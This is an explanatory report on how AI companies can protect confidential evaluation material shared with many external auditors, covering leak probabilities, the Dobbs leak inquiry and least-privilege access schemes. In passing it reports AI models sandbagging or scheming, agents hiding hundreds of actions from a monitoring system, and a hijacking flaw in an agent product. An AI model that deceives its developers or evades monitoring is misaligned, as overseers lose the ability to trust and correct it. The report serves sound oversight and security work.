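# Protecting confidential AI evaluation results shared with many external auditors

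## What is shared with AI auditors, and who receives it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or could escape its developer's control. They also bring in outsiders to repeat or extend those tests, and these outsiders need things the public does not have. In 2023 they needed little more than an early copy of a model. By late 2026 they may need internal test results, source code, records of training and interviews with staff. Some of this would harm the company, its users or strangers if it reached the wrong people.

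An external auditor is any outside person or body that examines an AI company's models, safeguards or claims. Many who do this work prefer "evaluator" or "assessor". A financial auditor follows professional standards and often has legal powers to demand documents, while most AI auditors have no such powers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, has described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots and said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and lacked the access a proper evaluation needs. With GPT-4, for instance, the testers could not train the model further and never saw the version that OpenAI released.

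Access has deepened since then. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given early checkpoints of its o3 model (saved states of a model still in development) to the American and British government institutes and three private testing groups. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

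### The kinds of confidential material

Capability scores of unreleased models usually do the least damage if leaked. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic gave METR such scores in 2026, along with internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, for a study of how fast the company's development was moving. A rival who saw the scores would learn how far ahead or behind it was, and an investor could use them to price the shares that Anthropic was preparing to sell. The harm falls on the company and mostly ends when the model is released, because developers tend to publish comparable scores at launch. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also tie confidentiality to release. They specifically list the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential,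 meaning models that OpenAI has not released by the date on which the tester proposes to publish, so an early checkpoint that is never released stays secret for longer than the finished model.

Raw transcripts are harder to judge. A transcript is the full record of what a model received, wrote and did during a test, and it often includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chains of thought so they could catch the model underperforming on purpose or scheming against its developers, because signs of this behaviour may appear nowhere else. A single transcript might contain a customer's name, a working attack on a piece of software and clues to how the company trained the model. A competitor could also train a model on large numbers of transcripts. Disclosure can harm the auditor too, because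 a later model may learn the answers to a test whose questions have become public. Nobody can set a single expiry date for a batch of transcripts without reading them.

If details of a model's dangerous capabilities leak, the main victims would be members of the public. OpenAI let outside specialists in biology and cybersecurity test models with and without the usual safeguards. It also asked a panel of experts to try out biological scenarios from start to finish on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, harmful or not. A finding that a model gives novices some help is fairly safe to publish, and OpenAI included this expert testing in the models' public system cards. The working notes behind the finding are riskier to share because they may contain usable steps. At worst, a leak could contribute to many deaths while doing the company little direct harm. Instructions for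 attacking a program become less useful as its users install fixes, but there is no comparable fix for knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which may stay hazardous for decades.

Weaknesses in safeguards are dangerous for a shorter time, but the danger can be acute until they are repaired. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), an attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI repaired both within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The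 UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen further reports about its protections against biological misuse, and some of the repairs required retraining a model, which takes longer. A company's word that it has fixed a flaw also doesn't establish when the details can stop being confidential. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

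The companies worry a good deal about leaks of their training methods, which are trade secrets, valuable because competitors lack them. Reuters reported in October 2026, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared auditors' staff would take such knowledge to rivals. A leak would end a research lead that may have taken years to build and would otherwise have lasted until rivals worked out the method themselves. The public may also have an interest in keeping these methods secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended heavy cuts to METR's study partly on the ground that naming the causes of the company's speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders who have not seen the missing passages cannot easily test it.

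An unredacted risk report, from which no passages have been removed for a wider audience, may bring all of this together. It describes what a model can do, which protections surround it and what danger remains, and is written by the developer or an auditor working for it. The full report is more useful to an attacker than its separate parts would be, because it shows which gap in the defences might let someone reach a dangerous ability. It also stays sensitive for as long as any passage in it does, so a report with one paragraph of biological detail may need guarding years after its test scores are out of date.

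### Who receives it in late 2026

A recipient is a person who can read the confidential material, so one organisation may include many recipients. The newest group comes from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The agreements provide for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Depending on the task, the four organisations may receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may also talk to the researchers responsible, according to OpenAI's list as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

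The auditors have different tasks and will receive different material. Apollo, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether OpenAI would notice subversion if it happened. For this, Apollo sees unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and can sample checkpoints and transcripts from it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI applies after the main training.

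Goodfire does not fit the word "auditor" well. Its researchers study the internal workings of models, and OpenAI says their findings are mainly for its own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The label matters little for confidentiality, since Goodfire's staff will see sensitive training material either way.

Critics consider the programme narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups appeared to have permission to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

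Anthropic started with a commercial partner. On 18 September 2026, it chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, including observing models during training, but says many details remained unsettled. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Six METR researchers have since received similar access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Their access is the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is on the lowest tier and carries out narrow reviews.

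The government institutes receive similarly sensitive material under voluntary agreements. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and could study its architecture. The British institute saw internal policy documents and versions of models with some protections removed, and met OpenAI every week. Specialist testers have narrower access. They usually examine one kind of danger, often shortly before a release. Apollo did this before it joined the embedded programme. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which also covered pre-release checkpoints.

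An Illinois statute will require the largest AI developers to hire auditors starting in 2028. No state requirement of this kind is in effect yet.

### Why the number is likely to grow

The published team sizes are small: six people from Apollo, six from METR at Anthropic, and one researcher each from METR and Redwood in the summer pilot at OpenAI. Several commitments suggest the numbers will grow. OpenAI calls its four agreements a first phase. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once and has said that Accenture will serve other AI companies, so one firm could hold the secrets of competing developers.

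There is also political pressure in this direction. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary text covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists third-party evaluation among the commitments, which fill a single page. OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for its November agreements. However, the accord does not specify how outside reviews should work, and a company could meet it with one small team.

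Illinois goes further by requiring a large developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, under SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The duty covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose confidentiality duties and other security rules, including on-site review.

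The Act also requires the auditor's report to name the personnel involved in the audit, which gives the developer at least a partial list of recipients. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. This could rule out some firms that already work inside the companies, and a developer would then have to give a new team access.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state requires such an audit and that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The statute lets a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead, if that rule requires equivalent audits. A single federal system might therefore limit the number of auditors, while similar laws in other states could greatly increase it.

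### Leaks, permitted disclosures and the means of defence

A leak is a disclosure by someone who was authorised to access the information but not to disclose it. It can be deliberate, as when an auditor sends a test score to a friend at a rival company, or accidental, as when an auditor attaches the wrong file to an email. A breach is theft by outsiders, such as a hacker who copies files from an auditor's computer. Each additional recipient can increase both risks, since there is another person who could leak the information and another computer that could be hacked.

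Authorised publication differs from a leak because the company permits it, as when METR published its Anthropic study after Anthropic had made its redactions. Whistleblowing means revealing suspected wrongdoing or danger, usually to a regulator or the public and often against the company's wishes. It is a protected disclosure where the law shields the person from retaliation or liability. The Illinois Act, for example, forbids developers to use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting violations. Because the law can permit disclosure as well as the company, a rule against leaks that exempts only what the company has approved will also prohibit reports that society wants people to make.

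The usual way to set these limits is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the recipient to pass on specified information. OpenAI requires one from its outside assessors. The excerpts it has published cover what the assessor learns about the company, the assessor's own work product and even the terms of the contract. They exempt information that is already public, and one excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court requires. The same excerpt ends the duty of secrecy two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. This time limit suits commercial information better than hazardous information. A description of a dangerous biological procedure may not be a trade secret, and it may be just as dangerous after two years.

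An NDA does not physically stop anyone from talking, so companies also need other defences. They can limit how many people see the material and how much each person sees. They can prepare to trace a leak, for instance by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. They can also set penalties for leaking, from loss of future access to a lawsuit. Tracing and penalties can deter people from leaking, but otherwise they help only after a leak has happened. That may be enough for a benchmark score that the company will publish next month. If someone leaks the steps of a biological attack, identifying them does not undo the leak, so most of the protection has to come from limiting who sees those steps.

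## Why a secret is harder to keep when many people hold it

Giving confidential material to more people makes a leak more likely, because any of them could cause one. If they all hold identical copies, it also becomes harder to find out who leaked.

### How the chance of a leak grows

Suppose that each recipient has the same chance, p, of leaking within a year, and that one recipient's behaviour has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given recipient keeps the secret for the year is 1 − p. The chance that two recipients both keep it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n of them keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A leak happens if anybody fails, so its probability is:

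1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the probability of at least one leak in a year is 4.9% with 5 recipients, 39.5% with 50 and 86.6% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration and does not come from any record of how AI auditors behave. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance that one recipient leaks in a year | 5 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
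| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

While the total risk is small, it is close to n times p, so doubling the recipients nearly doubles it. Growth then slows, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. At 1% a year, the sixth recipient adds almost a full percentage point and the 201st adds about 0.13 points. Adding the 201st still matters, because the expected number of leaks keeps rising in proportion to the number of recipients, from one every twenty years with 5 people to two a year with 200. The formula gives only the chance of at least one leak, and a second leak may reach a rival that missed the first.

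Time matters as well. Let λ be the rate at which one recipient leaks, measured per year. The chance that this recipient is still silent after t years is exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. For n recipients these chances multiply together, which gives exp(−nλt), so the probability of at least one leak is:

1 − exp(−nλt)

The two formulas agree over one year when λ equals −ln(1 − p), which is 0.01005 for a p of 1%. In the second formula, the risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Fifty recipients who hold a secret for two years carry the same 63.4% risk as 100 who hold it for one. If the material stops being sensitive after three months, the risk with 50 recipients falls to 11.8%. A company can therefore let far more people see a test score that it will soon publish than a dangerous biological procedure. At the same leak rate, a secret that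 must last thirty years has a 78% chance of leaking even with only 5 recipients.

People who finish an audit still remember what they saw. If a team of six is replaced every four months, 36 people will know the secret after two years, although no more than six ever had access at once. The chance of a leak over those two years would be about 11% if the risk from each person ended when they left, and about 34% if former members remained as likely to leak as current ones. The true figure probably lies between these, since former members can repeat a finding but may no longer have the files.

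### Grimes's estimate of the leak rate

Direct evidence about p is scarce, because secrets that are kept leave no record. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from three exposed scandals, to test whether thousands of people could have kept quiet about a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. For each scandal, he used generous estimates of how many people were involved and how many years passed before exposure. He then assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by that time and calculated p from these figures.

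Grimes's first case was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people over six years, which puts p at about 4 in a million per person per year. The second case was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. He counted 6,700 people over 25 years, and p was again about 4 in a million. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. He counted 500 people over six years, which puts p at 245 in a million, about 60 times as high as in the other two cases.

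For 200 auditors, the lowest of these rates gives a 0.08% chance of a leak in a year, and the highest gives 4.8%. Both are far below the 86.6% in the table because the illustrative 1% rate is about 40 times Grimes's highest estimate. The choice among his estimates matters just as much. At the lowest rate, he calculated that 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. At the highest rate, the same calculation allows about 20 people.

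Hagen's philosophical critique, *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), first objects to the choice of cases. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the sample may overstate how often people leak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, made the same objection and added that three examples are far too few. Grimes conceded that his sample might be biased, but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh this.

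The headcount is the most important of those assumptions and the weakest part of the estimate. The PRISM case counts the NSA's whole staff of 30,000, but Robbins thought only hundreds or even tens of people might really have known. If 300 people knew, the same method gives a rate a hundred times higher. If 30 knew, the rate is about 0.4% a year, which is not far from the illustrative 1%. Choosing exposed cases raises the estimate, while inflated headcounts lower it. Since nobody knows the size of either error, Grimes's figures cannot serve as a safe lower limit for auditors.

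Another objection is to Grimes's assumption that one leak from an insider is enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that several people had disclosed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described its cooperation with the agency in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun likewise tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972.

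Hagen takes this as a reason to doubt that large conspiracies must be exposed. For a company guarding test results, it suggests that Grimes's rates are too low, because he measured the time until the public accepted a disclosure, not the time until somebody first talked. A rival that receives a description of a training method can try the method without waiting for a newspaper to confirm the description.

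Hagen also relays an objection from the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who noted in 2019 that the people who exposed the three scandals had not been part of any conspiracy. Dentith described Snowden and Buxtun as outsiders who had discovered what others were doing. Hagen thinks Grimes could reply that all three whistleblowers worked in the institutions concerned and were insiders in that sense, but adds that the number of people in a position to discover a secret has little to do with an institution's size. Anyone counting recipients for an AI audit faces the same difficulty, because the access list may leave out an administrator who runs the auditor's file server and can open everything on it.

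Grimes's mathematics also contained an error, though it matters little here. A reader using the name nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that the formula failed whenever the size of the group changed. Some of the resulting curves showed the probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the group grows or shrinks. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size.

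### When recipients do not act independently

Both formulas assume that recipients leak independently. Grimes stated this assumption explicitly in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. He also treated the process as memoryless, meaning that the risk at any moment does not depend on how long people have already kept quiet. Real recipients have colleagues, bosses and spouses, so the independence assumption is doubtful, and it can fail in either direction.

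Colleagues who share a file server may all lose their material through the same mistake. Suppose that 50 recipients work in ten organisations of five, and that each organisation has a 1% chance a year of leaking as a unit. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 9.6%, compared with 39.5% if each of the 50 people had an independent 1% chance of leaking. However, 1% may be too low for a whole organisation, since any of its five members could set the wrong permission on a shared folder. Shared loyalties can also lead several people to leak at once. A bitter public dispute over whether a company should release a model could make many auditors more willing to talk, and a leak rate taken from a quiet year would not reflect that risk.

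Recipients may also pass the material on. Telling a friend is already a leak, though the friend may tell no one else. Hagen observes that outsiders cannot know how many secrets people tell their friends and relatives, or how many of those go no further. Each such conversation still gives the secret to someone who has signed no agreement and whom the company does not know about. If each of 50 recipients told one other person at the start of the year, and those people were as likely to leak as the recipients, the chance of a further leak would rise from 39.5% to 63.4%.

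Recipients also differ in how careful they are, and one careless organisation can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose five auditing firms have ten recipients each. In four of the firms, each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, and in the fifth, each has a 5% chance. Multiplying everyone's chance of staying silent gives a 57.5% chance that nobody leaks, so the total risk is 42.5%. If the company drops the fifth firm, the risk falls to 3.9%. If it keeps that firm and makes the other four perfect, the risk only falls to 40.1%. A company that looked only at the average leak rate across all five firms would miss this, and one that simply counted its recipients might remove the wrong ones.

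Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little a company can do once a recipient's copy leaks. That February, Meta offered researchers a family of language models called LLaMA. It said it would approve applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, and those it approved could download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Soon after applications opened, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. The files spread quickly through file-sharing networks, and some 4chan members claimed to be running the models on their own machines. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

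Meta's approval process controlled who received a copy but not what happened to it afterwards. This is a weak defence in a large research community, even if nearly everyone is honest. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The leaked files were also as useful as the originals, because a copied file stays exact, whereas a story about a test result may lose detail each time someone repeats it. In June 2023, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta what it had done to assess the risk and prevent abuse, and how it was changing its practices now that the model was available without restraint. Its letter contrasted Meta's downloadable model with those of other companies, which had kept theirs under central control.

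### Why identical copies protect the person who leaked

After a leak, investigators have to work out which recipient was responsible. If n people held identical copies, exactly one of them leaked the material, and no outsider stole it, each starts with a 1/n probability of being the source, provided nothing else distinguishes them. That probability is 20% with 5 holders but only 0.5% with 200, which gives investigators almost nothing to go on until they find evidence beyond the leaked text.

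Investigators can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much evidence they need to identify a leaker. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clue if the suspect leaked divided by its probability if the suspect did not. Suppose that a leaked test result appears in a newspaper, and phone records show that one recipient called the reporter that week. If a guilty recipient would have such a record 80% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time, perhaps because auditors talk to the press about other matters, the likelihood ratio is 40. If all n recipients were equally suspect at first and investigators have not yet looked at anyone else's records, the probability that the caller is the source is 40 / (40 + n − 1).

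| Number of holders | Suspicion at the start | After the phone record | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 90.9% | 76 |
| 50 | 2% | 44.9% | 931 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 16.7% | 3,781 |

The same phone record is nearly conclusive when 5 people hold the secret, but when 50 do, the caller is more likely innocent than guilty. With 50 holders, about one innocent person will have called the reporter by chance, and with 200, about four will have. If investigators obtain the phone records of all 50 and find no other call to the reporter, the probability that the caller is the source rises to about 80%. Alternatively, a second, independent clue that is 25 times as likely for the source as for an innocent person would raise the probability to just over 95%, even without checking the other 49 people's records. Access logs and individually marked copies, if set up before a leak,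 can provide such clues.

Someone who knows that 200 others have the same file also knows that suspicion after a leak would at first be spread across all of them, and a penalty deters less when it is unlikely to be imposed. Each person's chance of leaking may therefore rise with the size of the group, so that wider sharing adds more potential leakers and also makes each one more likely to leak. If moving to 50 recipients raised each one's yearly chance of leaking from 1% to 2%, for example, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63.6% instead of 39.5%. That increase is a guess. Some recipients will not know how many others have the file, and people who leak by accident don't weigh the risk of being caught.

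### The inquiry into the Dobbs leak

The US Supreme Court faced this attribution problem on 2 May 2022, when the news outlet Politico published a draft of the Court's opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case that ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. The Chief Justice told the Marshal, the officer in charge of the Court's security, to find the source. The Court published her findings with its *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023).

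The Marshal found that 82 employees, in addition to the Justices, had access to the draft. The Court emailed it on 10 February to a list with 70 active users, and eight more employees received it by email on 22 March. Two others opened it in other ways, and another two could have read paper copies in the Justices' offices. Thirty-four people confirmed printing the draft, many of them more than once, and four were unsure whether they had.

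Her team held 126 formal interviews with 97 employees, all of whom denied disclosing the opinion and signed sworn statements, which exposed them to prosecution if they lied. Investigators examined laptops, phones and call records, and compared the image on Politico's website with sample pages from the Court's printers and copiers. They found nothing that pointed to a source. Some networked printers had kept very few records, and many of the others stored only their last 60 or so print jobs in their own memory. The Marshal concluded that she could not identify anyone even by a preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that a person be more likely than not to be responsible.

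Including the nine Justices, 91 people had access. If all had been equally suspect, each would have started with a 1.1% chance of being the source. To raise one person's chance above 50%, investigators would have needed evidence more than 90 times as likely if that person was the source as if they were innocent. With five people, evidence more than 4 times as likely would have been enough. But the records were so poor that the inquiry might have failed even with a much shorter list, and investigators could not completely rule out a hack or a copy left in a public place. The Marshal reported that too many people had access to sensitive documents and that the Court had no adequate way to track printing and copying.

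The interviews also revealed leaks that nobody had been looking for. Some employees admitted telling their spouse or partner about the draft or the Justices' votes, and some thought the rules allowed them to share confidential details of their work at home. If only three of the 97 people interviewed had done so, that would be about 3% in under three months, at an institution that trains its staff in confidentiality. Grimes's estimates range from 4 to 245 in a million over a year. The two figures measure different things, since a conversation at home rarely reaches a newspaper, but a company that shares a dangerous finding with auditors may still care about such conversations.

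The investigation did not treat all possible sources alike. Dallas recounted in *Will the mystery of the Dobbs leak ever be solved?* (March 2026) that the Marshal spoke to every Justice but did not ask them to swear they were not the source. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the draft, said in 2023 that he had "a pretty good idea who is responsible" but that naming somebody required a different level of proof. The Court has since begun having employees sign non-disclosure agreements, although it is doubtful whether anyone could enforce them.

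Federal prosecutors have now taken up the search. In November 2026, TheWrap's *DOJ Intensifies Criminal Probe Into Supreme Court's Politico Leak* relayed a New York Times report that prosecutors had issued grand jury subpoenas and were seeking testimony from people who worked at the Court in 2022. They had announced no charges. Castro (2026) noted in *DOJ launches criminal probe into Supreme Court* that some of the laws that could apply set a five-year limit on bringing a case, so prosecutors may not have long.

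## Deciding which auditor sees which material

Few members of an audit team need to read everything a company is willing to show the team. Under the rule of least privilege, each recipient gets only the access required for their assigned task. If a company applies this rule well, fewer people can leak any one item. People can disagree about what an auditor needs, so the company and the auditors have to settle this before anyone opens a file.

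The first step is to list the claims that the audit will check. A claim such as "The company released no model while a recorded safety objection was unresolved" is specific enough to show which files an auditor should read, but "The model is safe" is too vague.

They then list the evidence that each claim needs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) matches evidence to tests in this way. To check the claim about safety objections, an auditor would read the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee. To check that the company released the same model it had tested, an auditor would compare the weights of the two versions. The auditor could do this without seeing the weights, by comparing two hashes (short strings computed from the files), if the auditor could trust whoever computed them. Such substitutes are worth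 looking for at this stage because they reduce the amount of confidential material that auditors receive and could leak.

Each item goes to the smallest group able to judge it. One person is usually too few, since nobody else could catch that person's mistakes. Every grant of access also needs to expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Access to a test score might end when the company publishes the score, and access to a report of a safeguard flaw might end when the auditors have confirmed the repair. Someone records every exception, including the reason, who approved it and when it ends.

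### An example with 12 auditors

Suppose a company invites 12 auditors to examine an unreleased model. Two lead the audit, two are biologists, three are security specialists, four study how models behave, and one checks whether the company follows its own release rules. The company has five kinds of confidential material and at first puts all of it in one shared folder.

The auditors agree to check four claims: that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons, that its safeguards work, that training did not reward it for deceiving its monitors, and that the company followed its release rules. They then divide the material by claim.

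| Material | Who needs it | Readers before | Readers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Both leads, both biologists, the release-rules reviewer | 12 | 5 |
| Raw test transcripts | The four behaviour researchers | 12 | 4 |
| Notes from biological tests | Both biologists | 12 | 2 |
| Reports of unrepaired safeguard flaws | The three security specialists | 12 | 3 |
| Training records | Two of the behaviour researchers | 12 | 2 |

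Counting each reader of each item separately, the total falls from 60 to 16. All 12 people still hold something confidential. If each has the illustrative 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks something is still 11.4%, but most of them no longer have the most dangerous material to leak. The yearly chance that an auditor leaks the biological notes falls from 11.4% to 2.0%. If the notes do leak and an auditor was the source, each of the two biologists starts with a 50% chance of being responsible, compared with 8.3% when all 12 auditors had the notes. The company's own staff would remain suspects in either case.

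Expiry dates help less with the biological notes, because readers will remember them. If the two biologists' risk of leaking stayed constant for thirty years, the chance of a leak over that period would be 45%. That is much lower than the 97% for 12 readers, but still high for such dangerous material. The company might therefore ask whether the biologists need the dangerous steps, or only the results and a description of the method.

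The division will also need exceptions. A behaviour researcher might find 40 transcripts in which the model answered biology questions unexpectedly badly, and be unable to tell whether it was withholding correct answers. The team could give one biologist access to those transcripts for a week without opening the whole archive. Without end dates, such exceptions would gradually undo the division. If each week the team gave one more person permanent access to one item, all 12 auditors could read everything again after 44 weeks.

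### METR's confidentiality policy

METR applies least privilege to its own staff. It receives secrets from developers, governments and other research groups, so a careless staff member could tell one developer about another's unreleased model. Its policy, described in February 2026, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to a level closed to most staff. Only the researchers directly involved may know the most restricted information, which includes an unreleased model's capabilities, the timetable for testing it and the name of its developer. More of the staff can see METR's test methods and tasks, much of which it eventually publishes.

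METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and calls its developer the "playful-panda lab". Staff use these names even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, so an eavesdropper or somebody who receives a message by mistake learns less. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Nobody else at METR can run the model or read its outputs.

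METR prefixes documents and chat channels with their confidentiality level, so staff do not have to remember it. Software prevents staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for external sharing. In individual training, new staff practise answering sensitive questions live. The policy provides standard responses and lists common mistakes, such as revealing names in calendar entries shown on a meeting room's display or betting on a public prediction market about something METR knows privately. Staff may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. They should avoid saying that no company has a model that can do a certain task, because a listener could take this as a report on unreleased models.

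METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong. The log could eventually provide the direct evidence about leak rates that Grimes lacked, but METR's description gives no count of the entries. The policy is aimed mainly at accidental leaks in conversation and through shared systems. A codename does little to stop a researcher who wants to leak, because that researcher knows which model it stands for. Restricting each project to a few people limits what any one of them can disclose and what an intruder can reach through one person's account. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

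### Tiers of auditors and levels of access

Gomez and colleagues propose a simpler, two-tier division for internal audit, the function that checks a company's controls and reports to its board. Companies can hire outsiders to do some or all of this work. Generalist auditors in the lower tier can read policies, governance documents, and staff and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators in the upper tier can examine model weights, records of attacks on the model, tests of dangerous capabilities and evidence from security incidents. They work in a clean room, a controlled space where they can study material but not take copies away.

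Gomez and colleagues cite the US Federal Reserve's rules on confidential information from bank supervision as a precedent. They say these rules restrict access by role, purpose and sensitivity. The comparison is imperfect because these rules are federal regulations, while an AI company can usually rely only on its contracts.

Gomez and colleagues also match the kind of access to the kind of information. An organisation chart needs little protection, while auditors should review staff communications under supervision. They recommend limiting time and the number of queries for the most sensitive technical material, so that nobody can extract it in bulk. OpenAI set such a limit when Apollo examined the chains of thought of its o3 and o4-mini models. Two tiers would not be enough for the 12 auditors in the example, because nine are technical specialists and all nine could read the biological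 notes unless the company also divided access within the upper tier.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) starts from what an evaluation needs. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice. The paper proposes three levels of access, each adding to the one before it. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels correspond to three standards named in the Code.

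| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it, including checkpoints and versions without safeguards, and read its chain of thought | Sensitive topics in its training data, its standing instructions, how its safeguards work, brief statements about the company's own tests | Best practice |
| 2 | Train it further on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | The detailed methods behind the company's tests | State of the art |
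| 3 | Inspect and alter its internal calculations | Full test reports and transcripts, the make-up of its training data, the thresholds of its safety filters | More innovative processes |

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels of access and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide the second level without serious security risks. The third level gives full access to a model's internals, and they found no case of outside evaluators trying this on a closed commercial model.

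Their scheme separates access to the model from information about it, which gives a company more ways to limit exposure. A company worried about its training secrets could give evaluators few documents but let them study the model closely through an interface, keeping the weights on its own servers. How much material is useful to share also depends on how long evaluators have. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short to make much use of a large archive. Sometimes a company can offer an assurance in place of a document. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This revealed almost nothing confidential, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

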